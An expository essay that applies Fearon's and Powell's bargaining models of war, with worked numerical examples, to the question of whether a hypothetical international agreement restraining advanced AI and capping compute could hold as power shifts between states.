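# Bargaining over Things That Shift Power, and Why the Terms of a Restraint Agreement Can Undermine It

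## When the thing being divided also decides the next bargain

States bargain over land, weapons, trade and technology, usually more than once, so it matters when the thing they are dividing is itself a source of strength. A state that cedes a mountain pass also becomes easier to pressure the next time its neighbour wants something. Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly in relation to territory. It also applies to proposals for a restraint agreement on artificial intelligence, in which states would promise not to build or use certain advanced AI capabilities. Such an agreement would cap or divide the things, above all computer chips, that decide how strong each party will be in the next negotiation. A power-shifting object is anything whose division affects the parties' strength in later bargaining in this way.

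### The bargaining model of war

Wars cost lives and money, and governments know this before they start one. So if two governments can foresee roughly how a war would end, why don't they agree to roughly that outcome without fighting? The political scientist James Fearon turned this puzzle into a small model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and much later work builds on it.

Two states, A and B, are bargaining over something of total size 1. A deal gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight instead, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything, but A loses an amount cA and B an amount cB by fighting, whoever wins. On average, fighting is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers to fighting any deal that gives it more than p − cA. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − cB, so x must be below p + cB. The deals between those two limits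 make up the bargaining range.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Each can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war, so both would accept any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. This range is 0.2 wide, the sum of the two losses, so it never closes as long as fighting involves some loss. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, which is just as wide. A stronger state gets a better deal, but its strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight.

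Fearon defines the costs of war relative to what a state stands to gain, so they depend on more than deaths and destruction. Two states with little to win from each other have high costs in this sense even if a war would do little damage. When the prize is enormous, the same damage counts for less and the bargaining range is narrower. Anyone who thinks that advanced AI is the largest prize in history should therefore expect a narrow range, unless the costs of a conflict over it are enormous too.

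If a range always exists, something must stop states from finding it or staying inside it, and Fearon considers three explanations. He gives little weight to the idea that some prizes can't be split, since states can usually add money or other issues to balance the deal. He takes private information more seriously. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate. If A and B both believe they would win with probability 0.7, each will hold out for at least 0.6, and no split gives both of them that much. The third explanation is the commitment problem, which can make a deal fail even when both sides agree on every fact.

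Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that the bargaining model has displaced older theories of war in widely used textbooks, and they name the rationality of leaders as its main challenge. Fearon treats each state as a single calculating actor and sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while their citizens bear the costs. So the model is a guide to what a clear-headed government would accept. Real governments reject some deals that such a government would accept and sign some that it would refuse.

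### Promises about the next round

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that states, with no authority above them, may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement and may also have reasons to break it. When both are true, they can still fail to reach a deal that everyone prefers to war. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell adds that the two sides can commit to how they divide today's benefits but not to how they will divide tomorrow's.

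To show the effect of this, a model needs a discount factor, δ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a side values a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today, and the same benefit the year after is worth 0.81. *Bargaining Model of War*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, also interprets δ as the likelihood that the next round happens.

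The following numbers illustrate Fearon's version of the commitment problem. The prize now yields 1 every year, so with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, holding all of it forever is worth 10 today. War still costs each side a tenth of the prize, which is a one-time cost of 1. If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning the prize, so its expected payoff is 5 − 1 = 4.

Now suppose both sides can see that from next year A would win a war with probability 0.8. A will then demand 0.9 of the prize every year, the top of the new range, and B will accept the remaining 0.1 because a war would get it no more. That yearly 0.1 is worth 1 in total when it starts and 0.9 seen from today. The most A can offer in compensation is all of this year's prize, worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to B, against 4 for war, so B attacks, even though a lasting even split would have been worth 5 to each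 side.

Fearon's general condition is that B attacks when δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)², where p1 and p2 are A's odds of winning now and from the next period on. With the numbers above, a rise in A's odds from 0.5 to about 0.57 is enough. The result depends heavily on B's patience. If B valued next year at only half of this one, no rise in A's odds would lead it to attack. The result also assumes that A makes all the demands and demands as much as it can get. If B could count on A to take less, B could tolerate a larger shift.

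The example involves no malice or misunderstanding. B fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, not an attack by A. To avoid a war, A would gladly promise to keep the even split, but B has no reason to believe the promise.

In that example A's strength grows by itself, but sometimes the deal makes it grow. Fearon's example is strategic territory, where even a small transfer may greatly increase one side's later leverage. He thinks this partly explains why Finland refused to give up some islands to Stalin in 1939. Powell's example is the fate of Czechoslovakia at Munich the year before. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) presents a separate model of bargains in which the current division determines each side's later odds.

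### Objects to enjoy, objects that win fights, and objects that do both

Whether a concession is dangerous depends on what a state gives up. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, separates "benefits", which states value for themselves, from "capabilities", which matter only because they help to win a conflict. A shrine with no military use is close to a pure benefit. Missiles near a border are close to a pure capability, since they are valuable only for their effect on the balance of power. Territory and money are both. A province, for example, feeds people and also supplies recruits and factories.

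These differences change what a worried neighbour can ask for. A rising state can pull back missiles or scrap warships to reassure a declining one and lose nothing else it cares about. Giving up some of a mixed object also reduces the rising state's own welfare. Chadefaux gives the example of China, which might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to calm its neighbours.

Compute, the specialized chips and running time used to train and run AI systems, looks like a mixed object. The same data centre can help design a drug this month and plan a cyberattack the next. A cap on compute therefore reduces a country's prosperity as well as its strength, so negotiators can't treat it like a cap on missiles. Know-how raises a different problem because, as Chadefaux points out, a state typically can't hand over or give up its knowledge and experience. He thinks this matters less than it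 seems, because such assets mostly work in combination with material ones. That would support restraining AI by limiting hardware, but his argument is about armies and he didn't test it on software.

### Why anyone would want restraint after human-level AI

The restraint agreement considered here is a hypothetical one that states sign after human-level AI, when AI systems can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The parties might limit how much compute anyone uses to train new systems, ban some uses of AI, let inspectors into each other's data centres, and share some of the gains with those who gave something up.

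Some writers want such a pause partly to allow a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what is worth doing with its future before it does anything it can't undo. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the name in a passage of his book *The Precipice* that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of the idea. Ord imagines that people who have made themselves safe from extinction could then take their time "to reflect upon what we truly desire". The philosopher William MacAskill has argued for something similar. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, collects estimates of how long this would take, from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years.

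The EA Forum entry also records a good objection. Removing nearly all risk of extinction would take large, irreversible decisions about global governance, settling space and enhancing human minds, the very decisions that the reflection was supposed to come before. MacAskill's more recent idea of "viatopia" partly answers this. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview, describes the aim as a society that can steer itself towards something good, and one of the questions is how widely to distribute power. MacAskill compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for deciding and left room to experiment.

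Still, the objection applies to a restraint agreement. Whoever drafts one must decide how much compute, money and access each party holds while everyone else reflects, and if those holdings bring more power, the drafters have already made one of the big choices. The time scale makes this worse. An arms treaty that lasts twenty years has done well, but an agreement meant to protect centuries of deliberation has to survive every round of bargaining, so even a small advantage has a long time to grow.

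### What happens if there is no deal

In Fearon's model the alternative to a deal is war. For advanced AI the alternative may well be a race, in which each state builds as fast as it can without fighting. Replacing the value of war with the disagreement payoff, which is what a side can expect if there is no deal, lets the model cover this case. Powell's handbook chapter already takes this step in general terms by treating the outside option as any costly use of military, economic or political power to impose a division.

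Chadefaux gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their navies. To avoid a likely long and expensive shipbuilding contest, they even agreed to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Arming costs money even when it keeps the peace, and Powell shows in his 2006 article that a state may prefer to fight now if the long-run cost of deterring an attack is higher than the expected cost of removing the threat.

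So the "costs of conflict" have to mean the losses from having no deal. In an AI race these include the money spent, the danger that someone loses control of a system built in a hurry, the chance that the race leads to war anyway, and the loss of time to reflect. If both governments take these dangers seriously, the bargaining range is wide. If one thinks it is well ahead and that racing is safe, the range shrinks and moves in its favour.

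Two features of a race fit the model less well. In the model, a war ends the game with one winner, whereas both rivals in a race may end up with powerful AI. This is a small problem, because p can also stand for the share that a side ends up with, as the MIT OpenCourseWare slides note. The harder problem is that racers can negotiate again a year after talks fail, with different odds. A refusal is therefore less final than a declaration of war, and a side that expects its odds to improve has reason to wait.

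Whether a race would have a single winner is disputed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay that applies Fearon's 1995 paper to AI, puts the probability above 50% that a country which alone develops superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) then gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no other country could constrain it. That estimate is one person's judgement, with no data behind it, but the argument holds as long as there is a real chance of this outcome. A country that might become impossible to constrain can't make believable promises about how it would then behave, and its rivals know this when they negotiate. The essay also points out that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it, so the private-information problem applies too.

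### Refused at signing, or reopened afterwards

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, splits cooperation between states into bargaining over which deal to adopt and then enforcing it. He warns that what helps enforcement can make bargaining harder. When states care a great deal about the future, they have more to lose by breaking a deal, but they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will live with those terms for longer.

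A self-undermining term, one that shifts power so much that the agreement can't hold, can do its damage at either stage. Suppose a term divides some AI resource evenly, but in a way that would raise A's odds from 0.5 to 0.8 by the following year. If B sees this coming, it refuses to sign, which would seem unreasonable to an observer who looked only at the shares. B would accept an even split that lasted, but it doesn't expect to keep this one for more than a year.

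Alternatively, B signs, perhaps because it underestimated how fast A would gain, because its government cares mostly about the next election, or because continuing the race looked even worse. A year later, A asks for 0.9. It doesn't need to cheat or hide anything. It can give notice that it will withdraw, or propose an amendment and let B work out what a refusal would lead to. B gives way because its fallback is now so poor. Inspectors can catch a party that secretly breaks the terms, but they are of limited use at this point because A is openly asking for new ones.

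## Working out where a power-shifting concession leads

Each time B concedes, A grows stronger and can demand more. The demands might continue until B has nothing left, or they might stop at a split that both sides can accept. B might also foresee these demands and fight rather than make even the first concession.

In a 1996 paper, Fearon works out when each of these happens. The paper is a conference draft, but it contains full proofs, and Powell restated its main result in his 2006 article.

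### The moves

The prize is now territory, and A starts with a share x of it. (A and B are Fearon's states 1 and 2.) In each period A announces a new division that gives it a share y, as if its troops had occupied a strip of land and were waiting for B's response. If B accepts, each side benefits from its share for that period, and then A announces the next division. If B goes to war to undo the move, the winner holds all the territory forever, and fighting costs the two sides cA and cB, as before.

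A's chance of winning that war depends on x, the share it held before the announcement. Fearon writes this chance as p(x), the power function. If B fights at once, A has had no time to raise troops or build factories on the new land. If B accepts, A gets that time, and its chance of winning in the next period is p(y). A period is therefore the time a state needs to turn a gain into strength. Fearon assumes that p(0) = 0 and p(1) = 1, and that A's chance of winning never falls when its share rises.

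### The largest demand that B will accept

Suppose that B values land in proportion to its size. If B fights, it wins with probability 1 − p(x) and then enjoys the whole prize in every period, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) today. War is therefore worth this much to B:

(1 − p(x)) / (1 − δ) − cB

If B accepts the demand y, it enjoys 1 − y for one period and then faces another demand with worse odds. To compare this with war, B needs to know what that later position is worth. It is worth at least as much as fighting in the next period, because B can always do that. It is also worth no more, because A will again demand as much as B will tolerate. B is therefore just willing to accept y when

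(1 − p(x)) / (1 − δ) − cB = (1 − y) + δ [(1 − p(y)) / (1 − δ) − cB]

The left side is the value of war now. The right side is the value of one period of peace followed by a position worth as much as war in the next period. Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives a version that is easier to use:

(1 − δ) y + δ p(y) = p(x) + cB (1 − δ)²

With δ = 0.9 and cB = 1, the values used in the rest of this section, this becomes

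0.1 y + 0.9 p(y) = p(x) + 0.01

The left side is a weighted average of the land A takes now and the odds that this land will give A next period. The odds have nine times the weight, so B is resisting the loss of strength much more than the loss of territory.

The equation also shows which way the border will move. A's share, x, grows as long as its odds of winning a war, p(x), are greater than x − 0.1, where 0.1 is B's war cost spread over all future periods, cB(1 − δ). If A's odds are exactly 0.1 below its share, the border stays where it is. If they are lower still, B would rather fight than accept the current split, and A has to give back some land.

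### Why neither side fights

B knows that each concession leads to another, yet in this model it never goes to war. If A demanded nothing, B would rather accept than fight, and accepting becomes less attractive as A's demand rises. Fearon assumes that p(x) is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in shares never makes the odds jump. B's payoff from accepting therefore falls smoothly, and unless B would rather give up everything than fight, at some demand it exactly equals the value of war. A can make that demand if it can divide the territory as finely as it likes. Either condition can fail, for instance when one mountain pass decides a campaign, and war can then follow.

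A could still ask for more and provoke a war, but it would be worse off. Powell explains that B gets the same from accepting as from fighting, so A gets everything the two sides save by staying at peace. From an even split, with a war cost of 1, fighting is again worth 4 to each side. Permanent peace is worth 10 in total, of which B gets 4 and A gets 6, so A has no reason to fight. The result also holds for states that dislike risk.

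In the earlier example of a commitment problem, B attacked because A's odds were about to rise whatever the two sides agreed. Here A's odds rise only because of what B concedes, and A chooses how much to ask for. A can always keep its next demand small enough for B to accept, without promising anything about the one after that.

### Three paths from an even split

Where the concessions lead depends on the shape of p(x). In the simplest case p(x) = x, so a state with 60% of the land has a 60% chance of winning. The left side of the equation is then y, and A gains one hundredth of the territory each period. If the territory starts evenly split, B has none left after 50 periods.

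That count slightly overstates how long B lasts. Once A's chance of winning passes 0.9, B's expected payoff from war is below zero, so B would rather give up and keep nothing than fight. A can then demand everything at once. If B can give up in this way, B disappears in period 41, right after A's share reaches 0.9.

In the second case, p(x) is a flatter line through the same midpoint, p(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x. A state with 60% of the land now has only a 55% chance of winning. The equation becomes 0.55y = 0.5x + 0.035, and A first demands 0.518. In each period A covers one eleventh of the remaining distance to 0.70, and it never goes past 0.70. At that point, A's chance of winning is 0.60, exactly 0.1 below its share. B holds 0.3 forever, which is worth 3 to it, the same as a war.

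The third case has a steeper line, p(x) = −0.25 + 1.5x, with p kept between 0 and 1. A state with 60% of the land has a 65% chance of winning. The equation becomes 1.45y = 1.5x − 0.015. A's first gain is 0.007, and each gain is about 3.4% larger than the last. B disappears in period 30, or in period 26 if it can give up for nothing.

| Slope of p(x) | A's first gain | A's share after 10 periods | After 20 | After 30 | Outcome |
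|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 | Settles at 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | B gone after 41 to 50 periods |
| 1.5 | 0.007 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 1 | B gone after 26 to 30 periods |

After ten periods, B has lost the most land in the case where it will end up safe and the least in the case where it will disappear soonest. When land matters a great deal for strength, B resists harder, so A has to ask for less at first. An observer who judged the danger by the size of the first few concessions would therefore rank the three cases in reverse order.

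The steep case also has a tipping point, at a share of 0.30 for A. If A starts just below it, A has to make concessions, even though it makes all the demands. Starting from 0.25, A's share falls to 0.10 in about 30 periods and stays there. Holding 0.10 for ever is worth 1, which is exactly what a war would cost B, so B has no reason to eliminate A. In the flat case, every path leads to 0.70 unless B starts with almost nothing.

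### What makes a concession feed the next one

Fearon calls the steep case offense-dominant and the flat case defense-dominant. The distinction depends on the slope of p(x) near an even split, which is how much a small change in shares moves the odds. Many scholars of international relations define the offense-defense balance by the advantage in forces an attacker needs, such as three to one. Fearon's function generalizes this idea by giving the odds for every ratio of forces.

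The slope matters because a concession changes both what A holds and what A could win by fighting. In the flat case, a gain of 0.1 in land raises A's odds by only 0.05, so A's share catches up with its power and then overtakes it, until A has no leverage left. In the steep case, the same gain raises A's odds by 0.15, so each concession puts A's power further ahead of its share and speeds up further gains.

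Straight lines are easy to solve but unrealistic at the ends, so Fearon also gives a smooth version:

p(x) = x^a / (x^a + (1 − x)^a)

The exponent a sets how decisive a resource advantage is. If A holds twice as much as B, A's odds of winning are 2^a to 1. With a = 1, the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67, and the formula reduces to p(x) = x. With a = 2, they are 4 to 1 (0.80), and with a = 0.5, they are about 1.4 to 1 (0.59). The slope of the curve at an even split equals a, so values above 1 are offense-dominant and values below 1 are defense-dominant.

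The smooth curves behave much like the lines. With a = 0.5 and the same discount factor and war cost, the border settles at about 0.71. With a = 2, the border has a tipping point at about 0.39, above which A's gains accelerate until B is gone.

The names can mislead, because "offense-dominant" here has nothing to do with the benefit of attacking first. Fearon shows how to add that benefit separately, by multiplying x^a by a factor above 1 if the attacker has an advantage and below 1 if the defender does. A larger advantage for the attacker tends to shrink the range of splits both sides could accept, and an advantage for the defender tends to widen it. A technology could score high on one measure and low on the other if, for example, resources matter a great deal for winning but whoever moves second does better.

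### How much harder B resists

Suppose that the land has no effect on strength, so A's odds stay at 0.5 whatever the division. A then demands 0.6 in the first period, B accepts, giving up 0.1 at once, and the border stays there for good. When the land does affect strength, with p(x) = x, B gives up only 0.01 in the first period. In general, the link to future power makes the first concession 1 − δ times as large as it would otherwise be, so the more B cares about the future, the less it concedes at first.

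This extra resistance slows B's losses but doesn't stop them. After 10 periods B has given up the same 0.1 that it would have conceded at once if the land had no effect on power, and A keeps taking more. B can't credibly threaten to fight over one more hundredth of the territory, because it would lose more from the war than from giving up the hundredth, even counting the loss of strength.

Both arrangements are worth exactly 4 to B at the start. B gets 0.4 for ever if power is fixed, but if power shifts it gets more than 0.4 for nine periods, then less and less until it gets nothing. A government that discounts at 0.9 is indifferent between the two because it gives the 41st period only about 1.5% of the weight it gives the first. So a government can rationally accept terms that would defeat the purpose of a long reflection, even if it knows where they lead.

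With more patience, B lasts longer. At δ = 0.99, each slice falls to 0.0001 and B would last 5,000 periods. This is partly because the model treats the cost of war as a one-time loss, which is small relative to a longer future. If war instead reduced both sides' welfare by 0.1 in every later period, the slice would be 0.001 and B would last about 500 periods. Fearon points out that the slices would still shrink towards zero as patience rises. They also grow with B's cost of war, so a state with more to lose from a conflict loses its territory faster.

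Fearon finds that B still makes concessions under offense dominance, even though a small concession has terrible long-run consequences. Those consequences make B's refusal more believable, which might be expected to freeze the border, but A responds with smaller early demands, which B accepts.

### Salami tactics

Taking a little at a time, with each step too small to fight over, is known as salami tactics. *Salami Tactics (2021)* traces the name to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of getting his rivals to cut away ever larger parts of their own party, like slices of salami. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, suggested that a child must have invented the method. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of it in the water than before. Then it wades about, and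 soon its parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight.

Schelling and Fearon explain the method differently, and the difference affects the remedy. For Schelling, it works because commitments are vague. Nobody goes to war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across a border, so a rival can test how far this tolerance extends while claiming that each intrusion was an accident. Fearon's model has no such vagueness. B knows exactly what A is doing and where it ends, but would still rather concede each slice than fight a war.

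If vagueness is the problem, a defender can draw clearer lines, or earn a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to. Schelling recommends building that reputation where the details of a commitment can't be made precise. He adds that salami tactics do not always work, and thinks the Soviet Union misjudged how much the United States would put up with in Cuba. A clearer line would not help B in Fearon's model, because enforcing any line is worse for B than giving up the next slice. It would help B if the concessions couldn't be cut into small slices, or if each slice mattered less for power.

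Concessions can also build on each other when nobody's strength changes. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining (2025)* analyses a game in which each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. Because accepting an unfair deal sets a precedent that others can use against a party, the party may refuse to compromise even at the risk of a breakdown. The paper also shows that when the players are patient and committing to a demand barely reduces their payoffs, there are equilibria in which they lose almost nothing to conflict. This shows that good outcomes are possible, but not that players would reach them.

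### Which results survive other ways of bargaining

Few treaties are negotiated with one side making every demand, so Fearon asks what would still be true under almost any bargaining procedure. He requires only that each side can choose to fight in any period instead of accepting a proposal. He also limits himself to peaceful paths on which the border moves in one direction.

His argument depends on whether a state is dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight now than live with the present split for ever. A dissatisfied state won't accept a peaceful path that makes it steadily worse off, because it would do better to fight immediately, while its odds are still good. So if either state is dissatisfied, the border has to move in its favour, whoever makes the proposals.

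Suppose war also costs A 1. A is then dissatisfied when its odds are more than 0.1 above its share, and B is dissatisfied when A's odds are more than 0.1 below A's share. In the flat case, A is dissatisfied with anything less than 0.3, and B is dissatisfied if A has more than 0.7. Any peaceful path that starts between those points stays between them, and any that starts outside moves into that range. The settlement at 0.70 is the best point in the range for A, and A reached it only because it made all the demands. If B made them, the border would settle at 0.30. We can therefore predict a rough balance whatever the bargaining procedure, but not a precise split.

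In the steep case, neither side is dissatisfied while A's share is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the procedure decides whether the border stays put or drifts. Once A's share is above 0.7, A is dissatisfied, and every peaceful path leads to the elimination or near-elimination of B. In the example that starts from an even split, A passes 0.7 in period 21. A fairer procedure could have saved B until then, but afterwards it can only slow B's decline.

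The case where p(x) = x is the least robust of the three. Neither side is ever dissatisfied, so whoever controls the proposals decides the result. Fearon also considers a procedure in which both sides state their demands at the same time and fight if the demands are incompatible. Almost any path of divisions is then possible, as long as it moves slowly enough. The steady slices of 0.01 therefore illustrate the mechanism well but are a poor guide to the path that real concessions would follow.

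The cost of conflict also affects how wide these ranges are. If war cost each side 0.1 instead of 1, the middle range would shrink to between 0.48 and 0.52. In the flat case that helps, because every path would lead close to an even split. In the steep case, an advantage of a few percentage points would be enough to start the slide. A high cost can remove dissatisfaction altogether. On the smooth curve with a = 1.5 and a war cost of 1, neither side's odds ever exceed its share by 0.1, so the outcome again depends entirely on the procedure, even though the curve is offense-dominant.

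Fearon also conjectures that if both sides have to agree to any change, a split that leaves neither dissatisfied will last. This would be useful for drafting treaties, which the parties can usually amend only by consent. But he did not prove it, and a veto over amendments protects B only if A would not gain by walking away from the whole agreement.

### Payments that can become weapons

Giving up territory is only one way to buy off a stronger rival. In *Bargaining and War*, a survey of formal models, Baliga and Sjöström (2013) compare payments that the receiver consumes with payments that make it stronger. They call the countries North and South, and South pays North not to attack.

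In one version, South gives North consumer goods. North can demand more in every period and can't commit not to. The two countries still never fight, because war destroys something and South can always give enough to make peace better for both. This result holds only if there is no limit on what South can give.

In another version, which follows Fearon, South hands over part of the productive resource that armies depend on. The first transfer strengthens North and should encourage it to ask for a second. Baliga and Sjöström derive the same slice as Fearon, cB(1 − δ)² in the notation used here, when each side's odds of winning equal its share of the resource. They also confirm that war never breaks out as long as the odds change smoothly. This result doesn't depend on North making all the offers, but the long-run division does.

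A payment can also make the country that receives it less aggressive, a point Baliga and Sjöström credit to the economists Beviá and Corchón. After receiving land or money, North has more to lose in a war, and there is less left to take from South. But North can also turn the payment into weapons and improve its odds. Whether North becomes more or less aggressive depends on which effect is larger.

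The same comparison separates the flat case from the steep one. Suppose A holds half of the prize. Keeping it forever is worth 5 to A and war is worth 4, so peace is better by 1. Now B gives A another tenth. If A's chance of winning a war rises only to 0.55, keeping the new share is worth 6 and war is worth 4.5, so A is further from attacking. If its chance rises to 0.65, war is worth 5.5 and peace is better by only 0.5. After a second concession of the same size, A would have 0.7 of the prize and a 0.8 chance of winning, and peace and war would be worth the same to it, even though B made both concessions to keep the peace.

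## Finding when a concession is refused or ends in conflict

Peace in Fearon's 1996 model requires that land can be divided into small pieces and that the odds of winning a war change smoothly as land changes hands. Real borders often don't meet one or both conditions. When even the smallest possible concession would weaken B too much, B refuses it, and the outcome then depends on whether A would rather accept the refusal than fight.

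### Losing a river line

Mountains, rivers and fortified borders can make p(x) jump. An army that holds a strip on the far bank of a river no longer has to fight its way across, so the strip may be worth far more than its size suggests. Fearon also gives the Golan Heights as an example.

Suppose the border runs along a river, with half of the territory on each side. As before, δ is 0.9 and war reduces each side's payoff by 1. A has a better army, so its probability of winning is 0.62. Keeping its half forever is worth 5 to A, while war is worth 6.2 − 1 = 5.2, so A is dissatisfied. But gaining any land across the river would raise A's probability of winning to 0.72.

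War now is worth 3.8 − 1 = 2.8 to B. If B gives up even a narrow strip, it keeps almost half of the territory for one more period, worth 0.5. It then faces a stronger A, which leaves it with 2.8 − 1 = 1.8, or 1.62 discounted to today. Conceding is worth about 2.12, less than war now, so B refuses and A attacks. Both sides would have preferred a lasting border that gave A 0.6 of the land, worth 6 to A and 4 to B. But A can't credibly promise to stop there, because once it is across the river it could demand much more.

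A much smaller jump would have the same effect. In this example, B refuses to give up the strip if doing so would raise A's odds above about 0.644, a gain of less than two and a half percentage points.

Suppose that the two armies are equally good, so that A's odds at the river are 0.5, and that a strip on the far bank would raise them to 0.6. Conceding the strip is worth 3.2 to B and war is worth 4, so B refuses again. This time A does nothing, because keeping its half is worth 5 to A and war only 4, and the border stays at the river. In the smooth case where odds equal shares, B started from the same position and lost everything, one hundredth at a time. The river protects B by giving it a line that it would fight to hold, and this protection lasts until A's odds at the river rise above 0.6.

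Fearon uses this result to defend diplomats' long-held view that imbalances of power cause wars. Critics of that view reply that a weak state can avoid war by making concessions to a strong one. That works when the concessions don't affect strength, but if a small concession would cause a large drop in the weak state's strength, it may prefer to fight. In Fearon's model, a rough balance of power is then stable, a moderate imbalance leads to war, and an extreme imbalance is peaceful.

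The jump may exist only in leaders' minds. Fearon credits the political scientist Harrison Wagner with suggesting that people don't think in smooth probabilities. They may believe that they have a chance with what they hold now but would surely be crushed if they gave up any more. A leader who believes that nobody could constrain a rival once its AI passes a certain level is assuming such a jump, and may refuse a small concession near that level even if the real odds change gradually.

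### Objects that come only in lumps

B can face a large step even when the odds change smoothly, because some objects don't divide into small pieces. Fearon mentions a group of islands whose surrounding waters are worthless, and stretches of land that nationalists value only as a whole. Parties bargaining over an electoral system may have only a few workable options.

In the steep case, B started with half the land and disappeared within 30 periods. If land can change hands only in blocks of one twentieth, the smallest concession from an even split would raise A's odds of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.575. B would rather fight than accept that, but A would rather keep its half than fight, so the border never moves. If A starts with 0.75 of the land, its odds are 0.875 and it is dissatisfied. Giving up another block is slightly worse for B than war, so the two sides fight.

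In his 2006 article, Powell argues that such cases are commitment problems too. Two states that both want a single indivisible object could draw lots for it, with each state's chance in the draw equal to its chance of winning a war. Both would be better off than in a war because they would avoid the destruction. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway. If the object is also a source of strength, a draw is riskier still, because the winner could use its new strength to demand other things.

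### Why patience makes both problems worse

As the earlier examples showed, a more patient B gives up thinner slices. If the land comes only in larger blocks, even the smallest may be too large for B to give up. Fearon shows that however finely the land is divided, a sufficiently patient B will refuse to give up even the smallest piece. In the river example with a dissatisfied A, the jump that leads to war shrinks with greater patience from about 2.4 percentage points to about 0.13.

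The value of δ also depends on how long a period lasts, and so on how quickly a gain becomes strength. A government that values a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain now values a gain next month at about 0.99. A resource that its new owner can turn into strength within weeks is therefore harder to hand over in lumps than one that takes years.

Fearon's one-time cost of war matters less as the two sides become more patient. Powell instead assumes that fighting permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize, so war stays costly however patient they are.

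With this change, the size of the jump that leads to war depends on who makes the demands. If the dissatisfied side makes them, any jump still leads to war when both sides are patient. If the side losing strength makes them, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), which is 11 percentage points when war destroys a tenth of the prize and 25 when it destroys a fifth. Powell finds jumps that large less plausible. The side that makes the demands collects what both sides save by avoiding war, which he describes as a cushion against a loss of power.

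### When a shift in power breaks an agreement already in force

Power can also shift during an agreement for reasons unrelated to the latest concession, as in the earlier example of a commitment problem. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) finds the same mechanism in models of several other conflicts. A rich elite launches a coup during a recession because it doesn't believe that the poor majority will keep taxes low once the economy recovers. Rebels fight while the government is temporarily weak. A political party that rarely wins office makes its policies hard to repeal while it can, even though this makes them less effective.

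His general condition gives a test for whether an agreement can survive a coming shift. Let A be the side whose odds are about to rise, from p(now) to p(next). The prize is again worth 1 in each period and 1/(1 − δ) in total. If B fights now, it can expect

(1 − p(now))(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole prize in this period. From the next period on, A can credibly promise B everything except what A could get by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most this much to B:

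1 + δ [1 − p(next)(1 − d)] / (1 − δ)

B fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and collecting the odds on one side gives

δ·p(next) − p(now) > d/(1 − d)

Powell states this condition in a more general form in his 2006 article, and it reduces to the same inequality with these war payoffs. For very patient states, the condition becomes his rule for preventive war, which requires the rise in A's odds multiplied by 1 − d to be greater than d.

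Suppose that A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.5, and that δ = 0.95. The left side is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.175. If war would destroy 10% of the prize, the right side is 0.111 and the agreement breaks down. If war would destroy 20%, the right side is 0.25 and the agreement can survive. The two sides are equal when war would destroy about 15% of the prize.

The reason is easier to see by adding up what each side could get by force.

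| | War destroys a tenth | War destroys a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| What B can get by fighting now | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| What A can get by fighting next period, seen from today | 8.55 | 7.6 |
| The two claims together | 21.15 | 18.8 |
| Value of the whole prize | 20 | 20 |
| Can an agreement meet both claims? | No | Yes |

When the two claims add up to more than the whole prize, no division can satisfy both sides. This can happen because B makes its claim before power shifts and A makes its claim afterwards. In Powell's other version of this test, bargaining fails when one side's expected gain in power is larger than everything the two sides would save by staying at peace. If power never shifts, the test does not predict a breakdown.

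An agreement can pass this test and still fail, because the test assumes that B receives all the savings from peace after the shift. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize and the two sides split the savings evenly. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5 to B, which is less than the 11.2 it could get by fighting, so B fights. To keep the peace, B needs a little over two thirds of the later savings, but A will be stronger when they are divided. A predicted breakdown is therefore much more reliable than a predicted survival.

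Powell applies the same reasoning to the advantage of striking first. A state that holds back lets its rival strike first, which shifts the odds towards the rival just as the rival's economic growth would. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, very patient states can't keep the peace when attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 11 percentage points.

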